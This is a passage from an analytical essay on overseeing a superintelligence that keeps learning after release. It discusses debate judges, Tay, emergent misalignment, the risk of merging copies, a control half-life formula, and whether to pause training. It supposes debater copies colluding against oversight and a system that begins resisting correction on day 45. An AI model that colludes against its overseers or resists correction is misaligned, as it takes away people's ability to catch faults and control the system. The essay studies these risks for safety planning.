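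Human judges are also slow. If 100 judges each settled ten debates a day and the system took a million actions a day, one action in 1,000 would get a debate. That rate would be enough to reveal a common fault, but it would be almost useless against a single disastrous action. Human judges and two copies of the system are the only overseers here that require no other AI model, so they fit the direct route best. But the project would then rely heavily on a guarantee that fails if the debaters work together.

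### A system that keeps learning after release

The system Sutskever compares to an eager student would still be learning when people started to use it. According to an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes (גלעד, 2026, *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה*), SSI's product is meant to adapt to each user in real time. Its first weeks of use would then be an intermediate stage, with a slightly different system for each user.

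Microsoft had a crude version of this problem in 2016 with Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Microsoft withdrew it after about 16 hours because users had got it to post racist messages, partly through a feature that made it repeat what they told it. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest a fault that would be harder to notice. A copy that worked for a company with careless security might continually learn from flawed code, and the effects might spread beyond programming.

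"An Emergent Mirage" points out that developers already find it hard to guarantee that they have removed every harmful example from training data. If a system keeps learning after release, they would not choose most of its data. The closest current equivalent is the service some companies offer to train their models further on a customer's data. "In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models" looks for safeguards to build into such training. A company whose system learned on the company's own servers could presumably build in safeguards too, though the data would be far more varied.

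Users could not do all the overseeing. Each would know only one copy, and Sutskever described how they might stop paying attention. He imagined an AI that earns money for someone, represents them in politics and sends a short report, and the person replies, "Great, keep it up." He called this precarious because the person no longer takes part. His answer, which he said he doesn't like, was to connect people's brains to AI so that they understand what it understands. That is too far off to help supervise the first release.

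A frozen copy of the system from before its latest period of learning seems a better overseer. This is an inference, since SSI has described no such procedure. The company could let its copies learn for a week, compare each with the previous week's version, and keep only the changes that passed its tests. Each overseer would be almost as capable as the system it checked. A project that went straight to its first release would then advance in weekly steps, with each version overseen by the one before it.

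Small steps would not make such a chain safe by themselves, because the risk that Engels and colleagues see in repeated rounds of oversight would return every week. They calculate the time after which the chance of still being in control falls to one half:

half-life = τ · log(1/2) / log(1 − p)

Here τ is the time between rounds of oversight, and p is the chance that a round fails in a way that permanently loses control. With weekly rounds, the half-life is 69 weeks if the risk per round is 1%, and about 13 years if it is 0.1%. The formula assumes a constant risk, but the risk could rise as the system learns.

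Merging what the copies learned would add another danger. Suppose 10,000 copies each have a one in 10,000 chance of picking up a bad disposition in a given week. The chance that at least one does is 63%, and a careless merger could pass that disposition on to all the others. Weekly checks would reduce this risk, but they would conflict with the company's promise to adapt in real time. The company could let each copy learn harmless details at once, such as a user's preferred style, and delay everything else. But it would have to know in advance which details were harmless, and that can be hard to predict. One model became broadly misaligned after learning to write bad code.

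### One project and its four jobs

A company with 200 staff might plan to train one system over 100 days and release nothing before it is ready. In the year before the run, the company could train small models, the largest about a thousandth the size of the final system. It could buy access to a leading public model to help with experiments on them, and train an open model to recognise the kinds of misbehaviour that the small models showed.

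For the first 30 days of the run, the new system is less capable than the best public models, so the outside overseer can follow most of what it does. By day 30 it has caught up with those models, and the company must choose whether to pause.

| Job | If the company pauses on day 30 and at later checkpoints | If it trains straight through |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of study | Small models, and each important checkpoint before training continues | Small models, and checkpoints that staff have no time to examine properly until the run ends |
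| Overseer | Outside models at first, then the latest checkpoint that staff trust | Outside models until they fall too far behind, then people judging debates |
| Researcher | Outside models at first, then a trusted checkpoint | Outside models for work people can check; empty for aligning the final system |
| Way for society to meet AI and for failures to show | Empty | Empty until the final system is released |

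If the company pauses, it turns the direct route into a private stepwise one. The copy from day 30 can then do roughly what OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted from its first automated researcher, if staff can establish without evidence from public use that it is trustworthy. Having no customers would help most during this pause, because nobody outside the company would be waiting for the next version. Investors and competitors could still make a pause of several months difficult.

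Suppose the system begins to resist correction because of something it learned on day 45. If the company had planned a pause for that day, it might notice, return to the copy from day 44 and lose a day of training. A company that trained straight through would still have that copy, but it would first have to discover the fault in a finished superintelligence, which would then have to let the company replace it.
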